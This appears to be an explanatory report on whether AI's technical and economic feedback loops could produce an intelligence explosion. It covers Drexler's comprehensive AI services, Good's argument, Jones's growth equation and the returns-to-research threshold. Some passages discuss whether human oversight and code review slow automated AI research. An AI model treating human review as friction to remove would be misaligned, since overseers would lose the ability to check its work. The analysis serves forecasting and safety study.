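# Technical and economic feedback loops in AI progress, and whether they could produce rapid acceleration

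## What are the two feedback loops, and what would count as rapid acceleration?

Artificial intelligence (AI) development involves two feedback loops, in which the product of one round of work becomes an input to the next. In the technical feedback loop, companies now use their AI systems to improve the research and engineering that produce better AI, which then improves that work further. The engineer Eric Drexler described this loop long before language models existed. In the economic feedback loop, AI raises revenue, output, or investment from people who expect more revenue, and these gains pay for more AI research, chips and staff. Experts disagree about whether the two loops could make AI progress speed up dramatically, partly because they define "speeding up" differently.

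### One turn of each loop

To train a model, a company runs a program on many chips for weeks or months, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. A faster program does the same job with less chip time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its Claude models, describes a test of how well each new model can speed up this kind of program. Staff give the model code that trains a small AI model and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run.

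On a real training run, the saving might be, say, a fifth of the chip time. The company could train the same model with less chip time, or use the time saved to train a larger model or run more experiments. One turn of the loop is complete when the resulting model is better than its predecessor at writing training code or at some other part of the research.

In the economic loop, revenue from AI models funds the development of better ones. Suppose a company rents its model to businesses and earns $1 billion beyond the cost of serving them. It spends the money on chips and researchers, who produce a better model, which earns more than $1 billion the next year. Investors can speed this up by providing money in advance, and they have done so on a large scale. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI companies are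 deploying more capital, relative to US national income, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, define the same loop for a whole economy as higher output financing further research.

Either loop can operate without the other. A model that could only answer customer complaints would bring in money for research but contribute no research of its own. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), reporting on a workshop with company staff and outside experts, says that researchers at the leading companies often use new models before the public release. The technical loop can therefore operate before any customer has paid for that model.

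### What goes into AI progress

AI progress draws on researchers, compute, data and algorithms. The researchers' work divides roughly into science (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which results matter) and engineering (writing code, keeping experiments running, finding bugs). Compute is the hardware companies use to train models, run them and experiment with them. Data once meant mostly text from the internet and demonstrations by experts. It now also includes problems with checkable answers, which let a model learn from whether its attempts succeed. Algorithms are the accumulated methods for turning compute and data into a capable model. They are unusual among these inputs because the research also produces them.

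Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods that get more capability from the same compute. Hardware progress means better chips or more of them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a training run that uses 1,000 chips today would need 500 in four and a half months and 250 in nine to produce an equally capable model.

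The technical loop matters so much because AI that can do research would let a company add researchers by adding compute. Doubling the number of human researchers means finding, hiring and training them. To add AI researchers, a company needs only enough chips to run more copies of the system, and a software improvement that halves the compute each copy needs doubles the number that can run on the chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and models in one test of AI research skill used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, while the leading companies currently employ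 thousands. The estimate assumes future AI systems that match human experts and need no more compute to run than today's.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The technical loop has three parts, which Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats separately. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip-design loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the manufacturing machines). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make the chips.

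Software feeds back fastest because nothing physical has to change. A company can put an improved model to work on the next research problem almost at once, while a better chip design must first be manufactured, and a larger supply of chips requires construction that takes years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes that an AI system can redesign its scaffold, the surrounding software that feeds it tasks and tools, in seconds. He contrasts this with better methods for the main training run, which take months, and a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips, which might take decades. Ord adds that the very short loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

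The software loop could act soonest, but it may not be the strongest. In a March 2025 note that it called rough, Forethought guessed that this loop had about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself once AI had fully automated the work. It gave chip design about 65% and chip production about 80%. The reasoning for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. These estimates consider only what the technology allows, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints. The software loop is also the most exposed to the worry that improvements get harder to find.

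### Three meanings of acceleration

Writers often call all of this "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, chose not to use the phrase as a technical term. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI development that runs without people.

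The differences are easier to see in doubling times, which are the number of months each successive doubling takes in some measure of AI progress, such as how much a fixed number of chips can achieve. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Course of progress | Months taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 … |
| One-off speed-up | 24, 24, 12, 12, 12 … |
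| Self-sustaining acceleration | 24, 12, 8, 6, 4.8 … |
| Infinite in finite time, on paper | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … |

A good tool delivers a one-off speed-up. For example, if AI assistants make researchers twice as fast, the doubling time falls from 24 months to 12 and stays there. The change can still be enormous. If the pace rose tenfold and then held, a decade of progress would take a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates pace from self-amplification in a mathematical model. In the model's simplest version, more productive research speeds up progress without affecting whether improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. A system can also enter the self-amplifying state before any acceleration becomes visible, so the current pace is weak evidence of whether it has done so.

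*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This condition matters because AI companies have been adding chips and staff. If doubling times get shorter only because investors keep increasing the budget, the acceleration does not meet this condition, although it might still be part of a working economic loop. Acceleration that comes from software alone, with compute held fixed, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

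Forethought uses a small example to explain such acceleration. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1% per period. Later it has 400 units of input. If output has doubled to 40, the system reinvests 4 units, and its inputs keep growing exponentially at 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, it reinvests 8 units, and growth rises to 2%. If output quadruples again to 320 when inputs reach 800, growth rises to 4%. But if output had reached only 30 when inputs first doubled, growth would have slowed to 0.75%. There is a feedback loop in every case, but growth speeds up only if output more than doubles when inputs double. Economists express this condition as a threshold for the returns to research effort.

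Growth that becomes infinite in finite time comes from a thought experiment that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the work of making that happen. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen within that time. In the table row above it, the intervals (24 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. A hundred doublings take a little over ten years.

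Ord argues that models borrowed from economics tend to merge these two cases, because in their usual equation any growth faster than exponential ends in infinity. If a model includes the time each trip around the loop takes, growth reaches infinity only if that time shrinks quickly towards zero. Real loops almost certainly have a minimum length. Ord finds it plausible that the growth rate will instead climb while AI takes over from people, settle at a much higher level once the loop can get no shorter, and fall as the technology nears its limits. Someone looking back might call this a one-off speed-up, though people living through the middle of it would have seen growth rates rise year after year.

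The infinite case therefore suggests that a model has left out some limit. Chan and colleagues offer a more useful standard for rapid acceleration. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A permanent doubling of the pace falls well short of that. A one-off tenfold jump in pace would be fast enough, but they also consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven explosion.

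Any standard for rapid acceleration depends on what one measures. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is logarithmic in those odds. Ord uses this example to show that whether progress looks exponential can depend on the scale. Much of the research avoids the problem by measuring efficiency, the compute needed for a given result, which has a natural scale. However, a rise in efficiency implies more AI labour, or cheaper labour, and gives little direct indication of how much more intelligent the systems become.

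### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The most famous description of the technical loop comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). Good imagined a machine far better than any person at intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, he argued, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

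The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but it doesn't specify how much better the next machine will be or how long designing it will take. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out in *The Singularity* that filling this gap requires assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than the one that designed it, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

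This gap has become the main objection to rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, and AI research may be no different. A growing AI workforce might more than make up for the rising difficulty, or it might only keep pace with it for a while.

Other objections concern work that AI cannot take over or speed up. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people still have to choose the research programme, in which case their speed would limit progress. Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe suggested that each round of automation might also uncover new kinds of work that only people can do. Experiments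 also need compute, models need data, and a large training run can last three months or more. The economic loop could weaken if revenue and investment don't keep up with the rising cost of research.

METR considered several of these limits, including shortages of data and compute and the chance that AI's skill at research stays narrow. It did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Toner and colleagues doubt that observation will settle the matter early, because people who expect slow progress can regard each newly automated task as an easy one, while those who expect fast progress can regard each remaining weakness as a problem that better tools will soon fix.

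## What did Eric Drexler argue about AI speeding up AI research?

Eric Drexler, best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, discussed automated engineering and AI that helps with AI research in "Thinking Machines", a chapter of his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He treated AI there largely as a tool for designing things, and thought it would not have to resemble a human mind. More than thirty years later, he made the technical feedback loop central to a theory of how advanced AI would arise, and argued that AI progress could accelerate enormously without any single machine that improves itself.

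### From nanotechnology to AI research

In the foreword to *Engines of Creation* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined that molecular manufacturing would let people assemble intelligent machines from trillions of tiny processors. Computers became about 10,000 times more powerful over the next twenty years, but Drexler (2006) wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. The advances eventually came without molecular manufacturing. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler attributes the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, to software that automated tedious mathematics, combined with huge datasets and graphics chips.

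Minsky had also chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. The two discussed AI safety around 1990, and Minsky told him to write his ideas up. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at a London conference, Drexler (2018) joked that he had put this off for decades. He gave the full argument in a long technical report with the same title (Drexler, 2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied the long-term effects of technology.

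Drexler says much less in this work about the economic feedback loop. He writes in 2019 that economic objectives will keep driving companies to automate AI research, and he names economic and military competition among the forces behind AI development. But he does not argue there that AI's earnings pay for more research, the step that would complete the loop. Davidson and colleagues make that argument, so the economic loop is better credited to economists like them than to Drexler.

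### Research as a set of tasks

In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. His 2019 report argues that if advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate or speed up every task people do, this must include the parts of AI research that people still do. Each advance then helps to produce the next one, and Drexler described the result as a technology base that improves "at AI speed".

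Drexler cited several examples. Researchers had used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to design the structure of neural networks and find better rules for training them. Other programs chose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training begins, such as how large a correction the model makes after each mistake. Drexler told his audience that a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently assured him that choosing hyperparameters would require human judgment. DeepMind then published a paper in which a program did it better than people.

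These programs searched only among options that people had defined for them. Drexler expected new kinds of options, and fundamental innovations generally, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he argued that in the near future, even narrow automation could greatly speed up testing human ideas and combining them with existing methods. As automation spread, researchers would spend less time on implementation and more on describing what they wanted and judging the results. Eventually, progress would also require fewer human insights.

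He called this process "asymptotically recursive", meaning that it comes ever closer to full automation. (He admitted in the talk that he was probably abusing the word "asymptotic".)

### Why the loop does not need a self-improving agent

Drexler thought that the feedback loop would run through the many separate tasks of AI research, such as designing training methods, building tests, searching for better network structures and designing chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Many people who took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion had instead pictured the loop inside a single agent, a system that pursues goals by planning and acting in the world. In their scenarios, this agent rewrites its own program, becomes more intelligent and uses the extra intelligence to rewrite itself again. Drexler argued that putting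 all the research tasks inside one agent would not make any of them easier.

Self-driving cars can improve without changing their own programs. The manufacturer collects the driving data that each car records, trains a better driving system on data from the whole fleet, tests it and sends it to every car. Drexler expected AI research to work the same way, with one set of systems developing another and each finished product staying fixed until its next upgrade.

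Drexler called his alternative comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program within limits of time and resources. For example, translating a book superbly might take vast knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but the system still only turns one text into another. Developing a new AI system is also a service. A collection of services that includes this one can extend itself to any task that people request, so the collection has general intelligence even if no single part does.

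Drexler also argued that AI would start speeding up AI research before anyone built an agent capable of improving itself. Building such an agent would require AI that was very good at AI development. Developers would already have weaker versions of that AI, and would naturally use them to speed up their ordinary research. He complained that people who expected no intelligence explosion until such an agent existed had become complacent, and he recommended watching the automation of AI research as an early sign of acceleration. This advice has held up well, as companies now measure how much their models speed up training code, and the results are informative whether or not those models count as self-improving agents.

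A feedback loop spread across many systems could still concentrate power. Drexler noted that if one organisation kept to itself the tools that steeply accelerated progress, it could pull far ahead of its competitors.

He also considered whether human oversight would slow the loop down. He distinguished three kinds of involvement. People who participate do some of the research themselves, so it may have to wait for them. People who guide the research set its objectives and assess its results. People who monitor it watch for danger and step in when necessary. Drexler argued that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main research loop, so companies could keep both without losing speed. This is plausible for a task such as searching for a faster training method, where a program can measure the result. It is less convincing where somebody has to check the work before the next step can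 begin. The human code review that held up work at Anthropic was participation in Drexler's sense, even though its purpose was oversight.

### Would one general agent do better than many services?

A questioner at the 2018 talk suggested that a system able to learn and do anything might be more useful and competitive than separate services. If so, companies would build agents whether or not they needed them.

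Drexler replied that agents were "great" and that many services would be agents, including self-driving cars. He was doubtful about training one system to be good at everything. Training requires some measure of success, and he could not see what single measure would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots. He thought of these as separate tasks, to which developers could apply the same general learning methods. He expected people to want a choice of plans from the system before it took any action with large consequences.

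Language models soon weakened this reply. A month after Drexler's 2019 report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Such a model learns to predict the next word in text on every subject, so training it toward this one goal gives it some knowledge of both chemistry and ancient Greek. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler compared what had happened with his expectation that specialised systems would provide specialised services. Instead, one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

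Drexler kept part of his argument. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which he took as evidence that general ability makes specialisation easier. He also saw no persuasive case that one powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of systems with limited roles. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, he still describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows.

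But companies might want an agent simply because it is quicker. If a research project passes through twenty specialised tools, somebody has to connect them and handle any problems between them. One agent that can do the whole project saves that work, even if each tool is slightly better at its own step. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* says that Drexler underexplores the question of when people might still want agents.

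The dispute affects how fast the loop might run. With separate services, a better program for designing chips doesn't directly improve the program that prepares training data, while one improvement to a general model can help with coding, data and the analysis of experiments at once. The general models that turned out to be useful for AI research are therefore better suited to rapid feedback than the separate services Drexler expected. His more basic point still holds, because a general model doesn't have to rewrite itself either. The loop works just as well if a company uses the model to help train a separate successor.

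The kind of automation also changed. In 2018, Drexler's best examples were programs that searched for network designs and settings. By his four-year review, the most striking cases were language models that produced training data for other language models and judged their answers during training. He was right that AI would take over parts of AI development one at a time, but he did not foresee which technology would do it.

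### Removing one bottleneck or all of them

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes the mechanism as a reduction in friction, the routine effort between having an idea and finding out whether it works. Before automatic differentiation, researchers worked out by hand the equations for correcting a neural network's errors, and repeated the work for each new family of models. Theano, an early software library, automated this. Better methods for choosing hyperparameters often make the search at least ten times as efficient as trying every combination on a grid. Other tools help researchers write efficient programs for graphics chips, which can make a new model design practical at large scale.

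Many of these tools are AI systems, so the research they speed up can improve them. The gains also spread because researchers in different areas are all slowed by writing code, preparing data, tracking experiments and managing compute. Drexler expects progress to be uneven and gradual, with small improvements compounding. He writes that relaxing one bottleneck makes only an incremental difference, while breaking all of them would mean a revolution.

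If an experiment has ten steps that take a week each, and each step has to wait for the one before, the experiment takes ten weeks.

| Steps that become ten times faster | Length of the experiment |
|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks |
| One | 9.1 weeks |
| Nine | 1.9 weeks |
| All ten | 1 week |

Speeding up the first step saves less than a week, while speeding up the tenth, after all the others, cuts the remaining time almost in half. A company could automate most of its research and see only a moderate change in pace, then a much larger one when it automated the last few steps. This makes it hard to judge the eventual effect from early results. A single step that is hard to speed up can also prevent the revolution.

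Drexler draws practical advice from this in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*. Research groups usually choose projects partly by difficulty, because skilled people are scarce and a failed project can waste months. He expects automation to shrink the differences in difficulty between projects, but not the differences in how much good they would do. A team that once spent months on one version of a design could test hundreds at the same time, and a complicated system that would take years to build might take months or weeks. He therefore advises researchers to pursue important goals even when they look difficult. He favours scientific tools and medical advances, and warns against work that would further weaken biosecurity or the public's ability to know what is true. He also cares about the order of discoveries, such as whether researchers learn to understand the inner workings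 of AI systems before those systems become more capable.

If difficult work is about to become easy, a team might do better to wait. Suppose a project would take two years today but only three months with the tools available a year from now. A team that waits for those tools will finish in 15 months, nine months before a team that starts immediately. Drexler answers that researchers discover that a problem has become solvable by trying to solve it. The teams already working on it also learn which methods fit together and will be best placed to use the new tools. That is a good reason to begin some work early, but how much of its budget a team should spend now depends on how quickly the tools will improve.

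### How fast would progress be?

Drexler designed his theory to hold however quickly AI speeds up AI research, and it does not predict the pace. He writes in the 2019 report that his model requires no assumptions about how quickly or in what order research tasks become automated. This makes the model hard to refute, because it fits a transition that takes two years as well as one that takes fifty. It includes no growth rate, no threshold above which progress would sustain its own acceleration, and no measure of how quickly improvements become harder to find.

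Drexler expects AI development at a pace that "has no obvious limits", and says that automation could raise the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". The second statement can be true without any acceleration. If 1,000 researchers make a certain amount of progress in a year, and AI later allows ten to make the same amount, the yield per person has risen a hundredfold but progress is no faster. As human effort approaches zero, the yield per person can grow without limit even while the pace of progress stays constant.

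Friction is also only one part of what makes research difficult. Improvements can become harder to find, which can cancel out the gain from faster experiments. In the table's example, making all ten steps ten times faster shortens the experiment from ten weeks to one. If one worthwhile improvement took five of the slower experiments, one after another, and the next takes fifty of the faster ones, both improvements take 50 weeks. Drexler gives good reasons to expect faster experiments, but his argument does not show that they will get faster more quickly than new ideas become scarce.

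Drexler estimated in 2019 that a computer performing a quadrillion (a million billion) operations per second could probably exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain. He reached this figure by comparing machines with the brain on narrow tasks such as vision, speech recognition and translation. If the estimate is right, affordable computers could do human-level work at superhuman speed as soon as the right software existed, and change could be very swift. However, the estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a finished system, not how much work that system would have to do to find the next improvement.

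In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler writes that AI already improves recursively, and that the full automation of research tasks is now a question of "timelines, not outcomes". The first claim is true in the broad sense of "recursive improvement" that METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) attributes to Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others. But AI can improve recursively without the feedback being strong, and Drexler wrote in his four-year review that strongly recursive basic research had "not (yet) occurred". The second claim leaves the timeline open, and the timeline is most of what people disagree about when they ask whether AI progress will accelerate rapidly. Two people could agree that machines will eventually do all AI research, while one expects a decade of progress in a year and the other expects the present pace to continue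 with fewer human researchers.

They disagree largely about diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can offset these, and derive the condition under which growth becomes superexponential, meaning its percentage rate keeps rising.

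## When does a self-reinforcing research process speed up, and when does it fade?

When AI systems do the research that improves them, each improvement also adds to the research workforce. Progress speeds up if this workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of new discoveries, and slows down if it doesn't. Most analyses compare these two effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. For fully automated AI research, the equation gives a simple threshold between acceleration and slowdown. Above the threshold, it predicts infinite progress in a finite time. Few if any researchers take that prediction literally, so recent work has examined where the equation stops being reliable.

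### How research effort turns into progress

Let A stand for the level of technology. For AI software, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines A by how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. By one simple version of this measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let R stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. The speed at which A rises is then

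dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, and at λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

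growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^β

More research raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it whenever β is above 0. If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, the technology's percentage growth rate halves each time the technology becomes twice as good.

With human researchers, R is set outside the equation by how many people companies hire. Suppose R stays constant, λ and β are both 1, and A first doubles in one year. The team adds the same amount to A every year, so the next three doublings take two, four and eight years. Steady growth requires more and more researchers, with A doubling λ/β times each time R doubles. If λ/β is 1.5 and the number of researchers doubles every six years, A doubles every four. As Ord explains, Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it also let the population grow, which supplied the extra researchers.

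### Closing the loop

Once AI does all the research, R depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore equals C × A, where C is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates with no new chips. If β is larger, the growth rate falls. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so acceleration requires r to be above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains the threshold in terms of cost. When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the supply of AI research labour, which more than pays for the next doubling of effort. When r is below 1, each round of progress buys less than the next round costs. (Ord uses the letter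 r for the whole exponent on A in the formula for dA/dt, 1 + λ − β. That is a different number, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a numerical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, the resulting four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps rising by only half each time, each later doubling is shorter still. At the threshold, the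 number of papers required doubles each time, and every doubling takes two months.

The same reasoning works for any value of r. If λ = 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate work, each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

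| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 53 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0, 4.8 | 4.4 years |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months.

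Duplication changes these numbers but not the threshold. For any λ, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If r is still 1.5 but λ is 0.5, each doubling is only 11% shorter than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 110 months in total. Two research processes with the same r can therefore accelerate at very different speeds.

### Why the series stops

At r = 1.5 and λ = 1, the thirtieth doubling would take about 11 hours, by which time A would be roughly a billion times its starting value. The doublings would stop getting faster before then, because there is a limit to what software can get out of a fixed set of chips. As software approaches that limit, even enormous research effort improves it very little, so Forethought expects r to fall towards zero. Progress would accelerate until r dropped below 1, and each doubling after that would take longer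 than the one before.

Nobody knows how many doublings remain before this maximum, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is close. Forethought sees no good basis for placing it just above human ability, because humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Training the first fully automated AI researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests plenty of room to improve efficiency. Even if r is above 1 today, it may no longer be above 1 after five more doublings.

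### An equation that leaves out the researchers

Readers may also see self-improvement written as dS/dt = S^(1−β), where S is the AI system's capability. In this equation, any β above 0 seems to rule out an explosion, because the exponent is then below 1 and growth is always slower than exponential.

That conclusion is right if research effort stays fixed, since, as Ord notes, holding the number of researchers constant in Jones's equation prevents even exponential growth. But if β has the same meaning as in Jones's equation, the conclusion is wrong for automated research, because the short form includes the growing difficulty of research but leaves out the growing workforce. An equation that contains only S has to include both effects, which makes the correct exponent 1 + λ − β. The "β" of the short form would therefore have to be β − λ, which is negative whenever r is above 1.

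*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids the confusion by counting each effect separately. It uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2/3, so that r is 1.5. A 1% rise in A directly raises the speed of improvement by 0.33%, which is the 1 − β in Jones's equation. It also supplies 1% more AI researchers, who raise the speed by another 1%, for a total of 1.33%. Since the speed of improvement rises by a larger percentage than A, the growth rate goes up. Anyone who left out the second effect would get 0.33% and conclude that progress must fade.

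The effect through the workforce may also be weaker than in this example, because it can pass through several steps whose elasticities multiply. If 1% better algorithms made AI systems 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable systems made research 0.8% faster, this effect would add only 0.4%. The total would then be 0.73%, and progress would slow down.

A value of β taken from one paper can also be misleading in another paper's equation. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology has no natural units, so data cannot determine β by itself. If one researcher measures technology as A and another as A squared, the second researcher's β will be half as large for the same history. The returns to research effort are the same on both scales if the calculation includes how research labour grows with the chosen measure.

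### Forethought's case for a software intelligence explosion

Jones's equation describes what happens after research is fully automated, but the switch to full automation could itself make progress jump, because a company could then run millions of AI researchers. Forethought notes that the first systems able to replace researchers might be expensive to run. If a system needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Software improvements would then make these systems cheaper to run. Forethought's rough estimate was that the doubling time of software efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months.

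A cautious guess is that a workforce 1,000 times larger would speed up progress only three to six times. That implies a λ (the exponent relating workforce size to the speed of progress) of about 0.2. If progress sped up in proportion to the workforce, a six-month doubling would take about four hours. A λ as low as 0.2 would mean that the researchers were duplicating a great deal of work, or waiting for something other than labour, such as compute for their experiments.

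Forethought leaves out duplication when it calculates how long later doublings would take. If r = 3 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With duplication included, at λ = 0.2 and the same r, they would take about 28, 25, 23 and 21 days. Progress would still accelerate, but much less dramatically, and for the first few months it would be hard to distinguish from a one-off jump. An estimate of r is therefore not enough to predict how sudden an explosion would be.

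The value of r determines whether the jump leads to an explosion. Forethought's best guess for r with a fixed set of chips was between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows either outcome. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data. Forethought concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if people did nothing to prevent it.

Progress that eventually fades could also be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to a year of growth in the capacity of leading AI systems at the time it was writing. Better chips and bigger budgets contributed to that growth, while this improvement would come from software alone, in systems already able to do all AI research.

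r is very unlikely to be exactly 1, but Forethought suggests that people might still keep progress close to steady exponential growth. They could impose restrictions when AI seemed to be moving too fast and lift them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed rules during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The case also assumes that r is constant, meaning that every doubling of cumulative research brings the same number of doublings in software efficiency. Forethought's evidence for this is mostly indirect. For decades, for example, the costs of solar panels and transistors fell by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubled. But making more solar panels isn't the same as doing more research, and Forethought accepts that another relationship might describe AI better.

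Tadepalli criticises a different assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, if an AI system can't do some essential part of the work, running more copies of it won't fix that. Ord, however, regards a model in which only efficiency improves as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

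### The shapes an explosion can take

The infinity in Jones's equation comes partly from raising A to a fixed power. Ord shows that if A instead grows at a speed of A × log(A), the growth rate rises exponentially but A is finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, because even a little duplication or extra difficulty would change the outcome.

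His more important argument is that growth can't become infinite if development cycles have a minimum length, however large the gain from each cycle. Suppose each cycle takes six months, and A doubles in the first cycle, quadruples in the second, rises 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, then to about three weeks. But only two cycles fit into each year, so A never becomes infinite.

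Ord proves that A can grow to infinity in finite time only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total and A eventually passes every level. If the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, so no finite gain per cycle, however large, can make A infinite by a particular date. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and adding 1/n to A in each cycle is enough.

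No real measurement could tell those two sequences apart. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm from a limited period of data that growth is heading for infinity. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be accelerating, but A could keep growing that way forever without becoming infinite. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their development cycles take.

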